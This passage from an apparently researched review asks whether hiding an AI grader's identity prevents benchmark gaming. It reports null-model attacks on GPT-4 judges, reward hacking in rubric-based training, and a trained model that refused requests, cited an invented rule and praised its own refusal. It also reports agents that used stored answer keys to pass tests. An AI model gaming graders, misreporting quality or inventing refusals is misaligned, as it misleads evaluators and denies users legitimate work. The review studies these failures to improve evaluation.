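These gains are all in Auto-ARGUE's scores, and the main study has very little human evidence on how much the reports themselves improved. The team read two reports on the Roundup request, one from basic Crucible and one from a version that had used both the prompts and the gold nuggets. They disagreed about which had more relevant facts, and one member found the citations in the second report more faithful. The comparison covered only one request, and the readers had built the system.

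In the companion paper, Dietz and colleagues add that, after manual inspection, they don't believe the original citations were wrong. They think the filter tends to select sentences that the source passage clearly supports, which makes them easier for a reader to check. If so, the jump to 0.932 came more from clearer citations than from replacing false ones with correct ones. They also warn that circularity may explain the near-perfect scores, and disclose that they had worked closely with the organisers of NeuCLIR and the developers of Auto-ARGUE.

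Better evidence comes from TREC 2025, where the team entered Crucible in several tracks. *Insider Knowledge* reports that in the RAGTIME track, on multilingual news, filtering raised citation support under Auto-ARGUE from 0.83 to 0.99, and the filtered versions barely differed from one another. In the RAG track, where people judged the citations, Crucible's scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The paper concludes that the filter exposed a weakness in the grader.

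That contrast is weaker than it sounds. Dietz, Li and colleagues note in *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025* that nobody in the RAG track judged the citations of an unfiltered entry, so the range from 0.59 to 0.80 covers only filtered versions and cannot show what effect filtering had. The two tracks also used different document collections.

The official RAGTIME results allow a more direct test, because human assessors and Auto-ARGUE scored the same entries on the same requests. The figures below, from *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026), give the share of sentences supported by their citations.

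| Entry | Auto-ARGUE | Human assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Crucible without a filter | 0.827 | 0.487 |
| Crucible with the citation filter | 0.946 | 0.541 |
| The organisers' baseline system | 0.771 | 0.550 |

The human score also rose, by 0.054, compared with 0.119 under Auto-ARGUE. If the two scales are comparable, a little under half the Auto-ARGUE gain was real and the rest was score inflation. The relative gains were closer, at 11% and 14%. Both calculations suggest that filtering brought some real improvement. However, Auto-ARGUE scored the filtered entry far above the organisers' baseline, while the human assessors scored the two almost equally.

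The human results also cast doubt on the comparison between tracks. Human assessors in RAGTIME scored three versions of Crucible between 0.54 and 0.56, while the counterparts of those versions ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 in the RAG track. Most of that wider spread therefore seems to come from the RAG track itself. Auto-ARGUE did fail to detect some differences between versions. Across eight filtered versions with different search methods and prompts, human scores ranged from 0.524 to 0.643 and automated scores only from 0.920 to 0.961, and the version with the highest human score did not have the highest Auto-ARGUE score.

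Because of an error in sending out the work, the human assessors never saw about a third of the sentence-citation pairs, and the organisers had GPT-5 Mini label those instead. It labelled them so strictly that the results are close to those from counting every missing pair as unsupported. The human scores are therefore probably too low across the board, and part of the gap between the two columns is probably unrelated to gaming. A difference of 0.054 between two entries is also small enough for these labels to affect it.

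### Re-ranking with the grader's own labels

An earlier experiment had a better supply of human judgements. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) tested Umbrela, the open-source tool that labels documents by relevance. The paper was a response to *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), which concluded that Umbrela's labels could replace human ones when ranking the 75 search systems in TREC's 2024 RAG track.

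That conclusion relied on Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Over all 75 systems, tau between Umbrela's ranking and the human assessors' ranking was 0.89.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every developer used Umbrela. They sorted each system's list of passages by the labels Umbrela had given in the official evaluation, and scored the new lists with both Umbrela and the human labels.

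| Systems compared | Tau before re-ranking | Tau after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

A tau of 0.84 means that the two rankings disagree on 8% of pairs, and 0.63 means about 18%. Among the top five systems after re-ranking, tau was −0.40, so the rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. NDCG measures how well a list puts the relevant items first, and a perfect score is 1. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on NDCG under Umbrela but between 0.68 and 0.72 on the human labels.

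The inflation of the top scores is hard to dispute, but the loss of agreement is harder to interpret. Among the top 20 systems, agreement was already poor before any re-ranking, and it fell only from 0.51 to 0.44. Sorting every list by the same labels also makes the systems more alike, and rankings of nearly equal systems are unstable whichever grader is used. Because only 27 queries have human labels, some of the disagreement at the very top is probably noise.

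The simulation also assumes that a developer has more information than they normally would. Clarke and Dietz re-ranked with the official labels, including any errors specific to that run. A developer who ran Umbrela separately would reproduce many of those labels but presumably not all. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit, like the first row of the best-of-16 example.

Yet the re-ranked lists were also consistently better on the human labels. For a real entry, Clarke's team re-ranked the baseline system's results with a language model and a published prompt, which moved the track's baseline from ninth to fourth place under human assessment and from seventh to third under Umbrela. Hiding the grader to stop developers from re-ranking with it may therefore deprive searchers of a real improvement, but if the evaluator publishes the grader and keeps using it, the scores no longer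 measure how large the improvement is.

### What the name alone is worth

There seems to be no published experiment in which developers learn only which model does the grading and everything else is held fixed. In the studies above, they learn the model's name along with prompts, labels or answers. A few details of those studies still give some evidence about the effect of knowing the name alone.

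The nearest case is another entry from Clarke's team, which they designed to subvert the automated grading. They pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary rankings and had GPT-4o judge them, first one at a time and then in pairs. *UMBRELA* (2024), which introduced the grading tool, also uses GPT-4o, but the team took their prompts from other research. The entry came fifth under Umbrela and 28th under human assessment. So at least this team could exploit a grader by using the same model, without its exact prompt. Clarke and Dietz argue that hiding the model would not help either, because participants could approximate the grading process. Their entry doesn't test that claim, since it used the same model as the grader. Testing it would require a matching entry built with another company's model.

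The Crucible paper also provides some evidence that systems do not necessarily gain much from running on the grader's model without being tuned to it. The paper includes two versions of GINGER, one running on GPT-4o and one on Llama 3.3 70B, which was also the grader. If graders strongly favoured text from their own model, the Llama version should have had an advantage, but it scored lower, with nugget recall of 0.167 against 0.230 and citation support of 0.438 against 0.450. GPT-4o may produce better text, so some self-preference could still be present, but it was not large enough to make up the difference.

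A developer also doesn't always need the grader's model to score well. In a 2026 shared task that again used Auto-ARGUE on Llama as the grader, Dietz and Yang ran Crucible on a different model, gpt-oss-120b, and left out the filter (*Crucible @ Rag4Reports*). A version that copied sentences word for word from the cited documents scored 0.965 on sentence support, the highest of the 16 entries, and also had the best overall score. Versions that rephrased the sources scored 0.684 and 0.783 on sentence support. Copying works because a document almost certainly supports a sentence taken from it. To think of this strategy, a developer needs to know that the grader checks citations, but not which model it uses.

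*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) told eight graders of medical answers which model had written each one. Self-preference fell slightly, by 0.094 ranking positions from 1.240 with the names hidden, so the graders evidently responded to the text rather than the names.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could fill part of the gap. Crucible's filter could run Auto-ARGUE's prompts on several models, while Llama still did the official grading and human assessors scored the same reports. If the filter raised the official score about as much with another company's model as with Llama, knowing the grading model's name would give little extra help to a developer who already had the prompts. If the score rose much more with Llama, without a matching rise in the human scores, that would be a good reason to keep the name private.

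## Experiments that optimise answers against a known grader

Crucible's filter could only delete sentences the system had already written. Other researchers have optimised answers much harder, with free use of the grader, and some then scored the same answers with a different grader. The second scoring measures transfer, the extent to which answers tuned to one grader also score too highly with another. The higher the transfer, the less an evaluator gains by hiding the grader's name.

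### A constant answer that outscored real models

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (October 2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested how far a determined attacker could get with a "null model", a program that ignores the question and always returns the same irrelevant text. They entered it in three popular benchmarks of open-ended answers, each graded by a 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Benchmark | Hand-written constant answer | After automated search | Best verified real model at the time |
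|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, corrected for length) | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score from 1 to 10) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The successful constant answer exploited the layout of the grading prompt. Constant answers that only asked for a high rating, or claimed to deserve one, won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0.

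The team knew which model graded the answers, had the official prompt, and could query the model through its public interface. They did not have its weights or use the test questions. For AlpacaEval 2.0, the automated search ran for 384 steps on ten public questions, which is 3,840 gradings if each step scored every question once. In a separate test with Llama 3 8B as the grader, searching on the real test questions raised the win rate only from 95.4% to 99.8%. Keeping the questions secret therefore gave almost no protection against this attack.

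These figures are for a grader that is now several generations old. The second version of Arena-Hard uses GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 by default, but newer graders are not necessarily safe. In an experiment from March 2026, described below, a small model got very high scores from GPT-4.1 without answering the questions.

### Selection, training and the point where quality falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton compared selection among drafts with training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human scores for every answer would have cost too much, so they used a model with 6 billion parameters instead of people to measure true quality. They trained smaller models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its scores. They then optimised answers against a smaller model and scored the results with both that model and the 6-billion-parameter one.

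The smaller model's score kept rising. The larger model's score rose, peaked and then fell. Two simple curves fitted its gain *R*:

selection: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

training: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the system's original ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant *α* reflects the early gain, and *β* reflects how quickly the smaller model's errors erode it. Both take different values in the two formulas. As *d* increases, quality peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) under selection and at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1) under training, then falls. Larger proxy models gave higher peaks.

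Keeping the best of *n* drafts moves answers along this curve slowly, with *d* ≈ √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*), which is 1.35 for 16 drafts and only 2.43 for 1,000. Training can keep moving them along the curve for as long as the developer is willing to run it.

Selection also works only if the grader can tell apart several answers to the same question, and graders may be worse at this than their overall accuracy suggests. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions and kept the top one. This achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. The best-of-16 example assumed a correlation of about 0.89, so it probably overstated how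 much quality a developer gains from selection.

Part of the problem was that GPT-5 gave two answers the same score in two thirds of comparisons. In a separate test on pairs of answers, Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare them directly, and the share of the possible improvement captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used more recent models to trace how a grader's scores diverge from answer quality during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini deciding which rubric items each answer satisfied. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers with the same rubrics. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off.

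To see how much of the latest progress was false, the team took the rubric items that an answer had earned since the previous check and calculated the share, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. These figures are probably underestimates, because an item wasn't counted if even one panel member accepted it. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the trained model peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

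The panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but it consists of three models and would miss any error they all share. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a way around this problem with a testbed where researchers plant known biases in the grader, so they know in advance which gains would be false.

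### Transfer in deliberate attacks

In the null-model experiments, the hand-written answer that won 76.8% of comparisons under GPT-4 won 2.9% under Llama 3 8B and 0.4% under Llama 3 70B. An attacker who had guessed the wrong grader would have won almost no comparisons. But a new search against each Llama model raised the win rates to about 95%, so neither model was safe once the attacker could query it.

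In this case, hiding the grading prompt helped far less than hiding the grader model's identity. With Llama 3 8B as the grader, Zheng and colleagues optimised an answer against four paraphrases of the prompt, then tested it on the real one. The answer still won 92.1% of comparisons.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the Llama models were harder to mislead than GPT-4 because they followed instructions less well. If so, the hand-written answer might have transferred better to a model as capable as GPT-4.

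Some other attacks did transfer well. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that one attack, tuned on Llama 3 8B, succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4. Results in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) were more mixed, with the same short strings succeeding 58.1% of the time against the grader Omni-Judge, 27.5% against Llama 3.2 3B, and at most 23% against graders from the Qwen and Gemma families.

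Results range from 0.4% to 88%, so an evaluator cannot assume that an attack tuned to one grader will fail on another. Hiding the grader's name still makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to find a weakness that several likely graders share.

### Transfer after ordinary training

Few developers write attacks like these, but many train their systems with automated graders. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that ordinary training can produce an attack even when nobody is looking for one. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the quality standard. They trained small graders from the Qwen3 family to imitate its scores, then trained three other small models to score well with those graders.

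When the imitators gave a score without reasoning first, the result resembled the 2022 curves. The training score approached the maximum of 9, while the score from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. When the imitators reasoned before scoring, both scores kept rising, but the team read the answers and found that a system based on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse requests, cite an invented rule against them, and praise its own refusal. It did this consistently across the 100 examples the team inspected, and gpt-oss-120b rated such refusals highly.

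The team then entered this system in Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The benchmark has a different prompt and different questions, and it compares pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. The system still scored 89.6% on creative writing, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's harder general prompts it scored 39.1%, and a version trained with a pairwise grader scored 86.2%. Hiding GPT-4.1's name would not have prevented the high scores, because nobody had trained the system against GPT-4.1.

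The result may not extend to unrelated graders. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, and the small graders had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter grader on the scores alone, it still agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as closely (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but systems trained against it no longer scored well with gpt-oss-120b. Agreement between two graders on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether a system trained hard against one will score well with the other.

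A company would also notice that its product refused to write essays, so the experiment is better evidence of what a model can learn in training than of what a normal developer would release.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to normal model development. They trained copies of one small Qwen3 model on medical questions and varied which model did the grading. They tested the trained models on HealthBench with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then had GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different model family, regrade the same answers.

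| Grader used in training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | −3.09 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | −5.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | −0.66 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.00 | −1.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | −1.19 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek together | 34.68 | 32.18 | −2.50 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini together | 36.35 | 35.45 | −0.90 |

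If GPT-4o-mini is the official grader, the first row represents a developer who knew its name and trained against it. That system beat the one trained with DeepSeek by 0.08 points under the official grader, but trailed it by 2.35 points when GLM did the grading. Its score fell by 3.09 points when GLM regraded it, compared with an average of 1.27 for the three systems trained with a single grader from another company. The difference of about 1.8 points is a rough estimate of how much knowing the name raised the score here. The total gain over the untrained model was about 8 points.

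This estimate is uncertain. Each HealthBench score has a margin of error of about one point, and the system trained with Gemini and DeepSeek together lost 2.50 points although neither grader comes from OpenAI. GLM is also just another grader and may make errors of its own.

The system trained with GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family as the official grader, showed the largest fall. If this was not chance, an evaluator who discloses the grader's family gains very little by hiding the exact version. Training against a related model would also be cheap, since the grading calls for the whole GPT-4o training run cost $18.42.

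The quality of the substitute grader may matter more than its model family. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b as the training grader, the panel unanimously rejected only 15% to 21% of newly earned items in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, and neither share rose over time. So a developer who doesn't know the hidden grader but trains against a strong one would probably keep most of the newly earned points under another strong grader. Those points reflect a mix of better answers and errors the graders share.

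The two training graders made similar kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions, although GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as gpt-oss-120b. In 36% of 53,447 cases, the grader gave credit for meeting only part of a requirement, in 35% for something the answer had left unstated, and in 29% for a loose match to the topic.

### Gains that come from the rubric

Some of the inflation did not depend on which model was grading. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three models to compare answers from the medical system they had trained with gpt-oss-120b with answers from the original model. The panel preferred the trained system on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

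On seven-point scales, the trained system gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only about 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. An answer could therefore earn points by listing more material, even if some of it was wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues say this explanation is based on a correlation and that they have not tested it directly.

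Training also made answers longer under graders from several companies. In the experiments by Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 4% of the untrained model's answers reached a 4,000-character limit. After training, the share was 16% with Gemini as the grader, 43% with GPT-4o-mini, 76% with DeepSeek and 97% with gpt-oss-120b. Adding a simple length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini run cut the share to 0.2% and slightly raised the HealthBench score.

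These results are probably the most relevant to a normal developer. As with padding, hiding the grader's name would do little to reduce this inflation. A better rubric or a length limit would address it directly, and an evaluator can publish both.

### Stronger graders, ensembles and reference answers

A stronger grader was the most effective defence that Mahmoud and colleagues tested. As well as reducing false credits, it roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine. Size alone helped less in experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, where larger graders that did not reason, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the fall in quality but did not prevent it. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b brought the grader's scores closer to the standard but did not prevent the fall either.

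Systems trained with graders that reasoned at length got higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, but the strongest of them did so with the fake refusals. gpt-oss-120b still did not detect this trick after the team rewrote its grading prompt to target it.

Combining graders helped only when the developer did more than average their scores. Liu, Harrington and colleagues found that using a plain average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores produced a system that scored 30.7 on HealthBench, between the results from using each grader alone. The result rose to 34.7 when they ignored the roughly 5% of training answers on which the two graders disagreed most. Their best method also gave more weight to whichever grader's score was more certain. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, it produced the highest score in the table above, and that score fell only slightly on regrading even though GPT-4o-mini was also the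 official grader.

In four more runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher mark in 99.6% of the ignored cases. The second grader seems mainly to have removed GPT-4o-mini's overly generous marks. A developer could use this method to avoid accidentally gaming an official grader. The results are weaker evidence about official panels, because none of these systems was trained against every member of a panel and then tested by that panel.

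*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that trivial replies, such as a stock phrase that usually opens a worked solution, could earn credit from GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4, even when the grader had the correct answer to compare with. Graders retrained on such replies credited them much less often.

Evaluators who use reference answers also have to protect them. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes agents that found stored answer keys in their working environment and passed every test without needing to know anything about the grader. Their true success rate was 68%.

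Where a task allows it, scoring by code avoids the weaknesses of a model grader. Liu, Harrington and colleagues also trained models on science questions and tested them on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test that code can score. Averaged over ten orderings of the answer choices, the untrained model got 37.0% right, and the models trained with a single grader got between 36.1% and 38.4%. In medicine, the same kind of training had raised HealthBench scores by 4 to 8 points. The comparison is loose because a multiple-choice test cannot measure the explanations that a rubric rewards, and some of the improvement in medicine may have been in those explanations.

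## What happened on public leaderboards and in competitions

Leaderboards and competitions give some evidence of what developers do when a public ranking is at stake, though nobody controlled the conditions. Experiments show only the effects that tuning to a grader can have. The best-documented public cases are AlpacaEval, which named its grader; Chatbot Arena, where anonymous members of the public do the grading; and WMT, a yearly machine translation competition that publishes automatic scores and then has people judge many of the same translations.

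### AlpacaEval and long answers

AlpacaEval compares a system's answers to 805 fixed instructions with those of a baseline model. By early 2024, GPT-4 Turbo served as both the baseline and the grader. For each instruction, it estimated the probability that the system's answer was better, and the average of these probabilities was the system's win rate. The instructions, code and grading prompt were all public, so developers could run the whole test themselves before submitting, as often as they were willing to pay for it.

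AlpacaEval began as a quick check during model development. Its designers put the two answers in random order but did not adjust for length, because people in the data they had studied also tended to prefer longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) write in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that its later use as a leaderboard showed how far systems could exploit the automated grader's preference for longer answers, probably much further than they could have with human readers.

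To measure how much the length of answers affects win rates, researchers added one line to the prompts of several models. GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise, 50% with no instruction about length, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Asking for detail raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, slightly above what GPT-4, a stronger model, scored with no instruction about length.

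The leaderboard of March 2024 shows how much length mattered among real entries.

| System | Answer length (baseline = 1) | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.68 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 0.56 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Snorkel's Mistral model, best of 16 answers | 1.28 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Contextual's Mistral model | 1.23 | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |
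| Yi 34B with PairRM | 1.07 | 31.2% | 28.8% | down 8 |

Before the correction, Snorkel's entry ranked second and Claude 3 Opus seventh. Dubois and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with developers of open models having exploited the grader's bias toward longer answers. Their caution is warranted because a snapshot cannot show whether answers grew longer in response to the leaderboard, and training with almost any grader seems to lengthen answers anyway.

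The full names of the three entries that fell eight places all include "PairRM", the name of a small open model that ranks answers. Their developers apparently used it, rather than GPT-4 Turbo, to choose between answers. If so, they gained an advantage with the official grader by tuning to a different one that favors the same kinds of answers. They may also have tried several variants and kept the ones that AlpacaEval scored highly, so the official grader may have influenced their choices too.

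The correction is a regression. For a system *m* and an instruction *x*, it models the grader's verdict as

P(win) = logistic(*a*ₘ + *φ*ₘ tanh(Δ*L*/*σ*) + *b*ₘ*γ*ₓ),

where *a*ₘ is the system's general strength relative to the baseline, Δ*L* is the difference in length between the two answers, *σ* is the standard deviation of that difference, and *γ*ₓ is the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function flattens out, so each additional paragraph counts for less. Dubois and colleagues fit the model to the grader's verdicts, set the length term to zero, and average the predicted wins. The result is an estimate of what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long.

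With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied by about 10 points between the concise and detailed versions, down from 41. As an independent check, Dubois and colleagues compared the leaderboard's rankings with those from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Across the 38 models on both leaderboards, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though with so few models the improvement could still be chance (p = 0.07).

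Developers could also game the length correction once it was published. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where they compared well with the baseline's. The plain win rate of these answers was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to brevity. A penalty on the length term reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. The correction also did not protect against the null model.

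Disclosure probably made GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward longer outputs a worse problem, but it did not create the bias. The bias existed before anyone published a leaderboard, and developers could have guessed it. *RainbowPO*, a 2024 paper on training models from preferences, treats it as common knowledge, listing longer outputs as a way to raise the win rate. The leaderboard gave developers a reason to exploit the bias, and the public code let them practice without limit.

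It also exposed the problem and helped people fix it. Two outsiders proposed length corrections on the project's public code page, and one of them, Balázs Galambosi, became a co-author of the official correction. They needed the answers and verdicts for this work, but would have noticed the pattern even if the grader had been anonymous. The grader's name seems to have contributed little to either the harm or the repair. When Dubois and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the grader with Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large, the ranking of five well-known models stayed the same, but this preliminary check included none of the heavily tuned entries.

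### Chatbot Arena, where there was no grader to name

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unidentified models and votes for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength *π* and assumes that system *i* beats system *j* with probability *π*ᵢ/(*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ). Nobody can look up who the voters are or run a copy of them, but hiding the graders' identity did not prevent gaming of this leaderboard.

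*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena using several sources that together covered two million votes and 243 models. From battles sampled between January and March 2025, it attributed 27 private model variants to Meta, all tested in the month before Meta released Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta's total was 43 when the Arena's separate leaderboard for images was included. Developers could see how their private variants scored and did not have to publish the results. No academic lab appeared to be testing models this way.

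As in the best-of-16 example, selection inflates the winner's score even if the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If this is a 95% margin, a developer who submitted 27 identical copies could expect the best one to score about 21 points too high by luck.

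Meta's variants presumably differed, so Meta could also select for whatever voters liked. In a second test, Singh and colleagues submitted two different candidates for a larger Aya model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference between the candidates. Their simulations are less helpful because the paper reports inconsistent gains, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

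The Arena's organisers replied that they had designed their policy to stop developers from reporting only their highest test score. "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly," they wrote. Simon Willison (2025) quotes this reply in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* and objects that it misses the main point, because a developer can test dozens of models, release whichever scored best, and have a genuine score published for it.

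Willison is right that the policy still rewards selection. How much this distorts the ranking depends on what happens after release. If the Arena scored the released model only on new votes, the part of its score due to luck would disappear, but any advantage from suiting the voters' tastes would remain. The organisers also said that the paper contained factual errors. Many of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena and began the study after its model appeared in fewer battles than it expected. That is a reason to give more weight to the counts of private variants and the two-copy test than to the paper's inferences about motives.

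The Llama 4 launch poses a more serious problem for the organisers' reply. Willison recounts that the Llama 4 Maverick entry with the high Arena score was not the model Meta released, and that the Arena issued something close to an apology. Anyone who downloaded Llama 4 because of that ranking got a different system. Such a mismatch can occur without a known grader or a lucky draw if the evaluator does not check that the entry and the product are the same.

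Private testing also gives developers data on what voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. The data can help developers prepare for future votes because visitors repeat requests. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To measure how much such data help, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. They kept the amount of training constant and varied the share of training data that came from the Arena. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard, a benchmark drawn from Arena requests, using GPT-4o as the grader.

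| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude from the flat scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, that the gains are specific to the Arena. This is only partly convincing, because a model could become much better at answering real users' questions without learning more facts, and MMLU would not measure that improvement. The experiment also used GPT-4o as the grader instead of people. If the training answers came from the models that had competed in the battles, some were written by OpenAI's models, and GPT-4o may have favoured text that resembled them. The experiment shows that training on data from the target benchmark greatly helps a model score well on it, but not how much of the gain was inflation.

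The case does show that a developer can tune a model to anonymous graders. Private testing let the developer query a large crowd of voters and learn their average taste. Willison gives bulleted lists and answers of a particular length as examples of what voters tend to reward. Individual quirks largely cancel out in a crowd, unlike in a single hidden model, leaving mainly shared tastes that anonymity does little to hide.

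It also makes the human check on AlpacaEval look less independent. Dubois and colleagues chose their correction partly because it agreed with Chatbot Arena, and developers with access to both leaderboards had reasons to try to score well on both.

### Machine translation, with human judges afterwards

WMT comes closest to a natural test of published graders, because its organisers rank the entries automatically and then commission human judgements. Most of its automatic graders are "metrics", models trained to predict the scores people would give a translation. Some compare the translation with a professional reference, while others, known as quality estimation metrics, use only the source text and the translation. The metrics' weights are usually public, so entrants can run them privately for as long as they like.

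Many entrants tune their translation systems with the metrics used to grade them. A common method is minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which a system drafts several translations, uses a metric to score each against the others, and keeps the one that agrees best with the rest. Others discard drafts that a quality estimation metric scores poorly, or train on a metric's scores. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this overlap between tuning and grading "metric interference".

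In the 2024 competition, two metrics, MetricX-XL and CometKiwi-XL, determined the preliminary ranking. The system Tower-v2 came first on these metrics in all 11 language pairs, but human judges did not rank it first in all of them. Tower-v2 had selected its translations with COMET, an older metric related to CometKiwi that was not part of the official ranking. Pombal and colleagues were well placed to examine this, since some of them had worked on both Tower and COMET.

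They ran a smaller version of Tower-v2 with different methods for selecting one translation from 20 drafts. The table shows the results for English to Chinese, where the effects were largest.

| How the system chose | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 |
| Best according to COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 |
| Best according to BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 |

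BLEURT is another trained metric, while chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference. Each trained metric gave its highest score to the system that used it for selection. CometKiwi's score also rose, whichever of the two was used, while chrF's fell. Pombal and colleagues warn against treating a gain of more than one COMET point here as near-certain evidence that people preferred the new translations, as it would be for ordinary systems.

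The average also doesn't show how often the metrics disagreed on individual translations. COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change after selection by COMET in about 63% of cases, but in roughly a third, the COMET score rose and the chrF score fell. A similar distortion appeared between COMET and human scores in the 2024 results. Earlier studies with human judges had found that selection with metrics produces better translations, but the scores rise faster than the quality does.

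Selecting translations with a language-model grader also raised that grader's own score the most, but less of the gain carried over to other graders. In tests from Chinese to English, Pombal and colleagues selected translations with Prometheus 2, an open model trained for grading, and with InstructScore, a similar tool. The Prometheus score rose by 0.52 points when Prometheus was used for selection, but by only 0.12 when InstructScore was used. The InstructScore score rose by 1.21 points when InstructScore was used and by 0.08 when Prometheus was used. A developer who guessed wrong about which of the two would grade the translations would have missed at least three quarters of the available gain. This is the best evidence from translation that a grader's identity can matter, although it comes from one language pair and two fairly weak graders.

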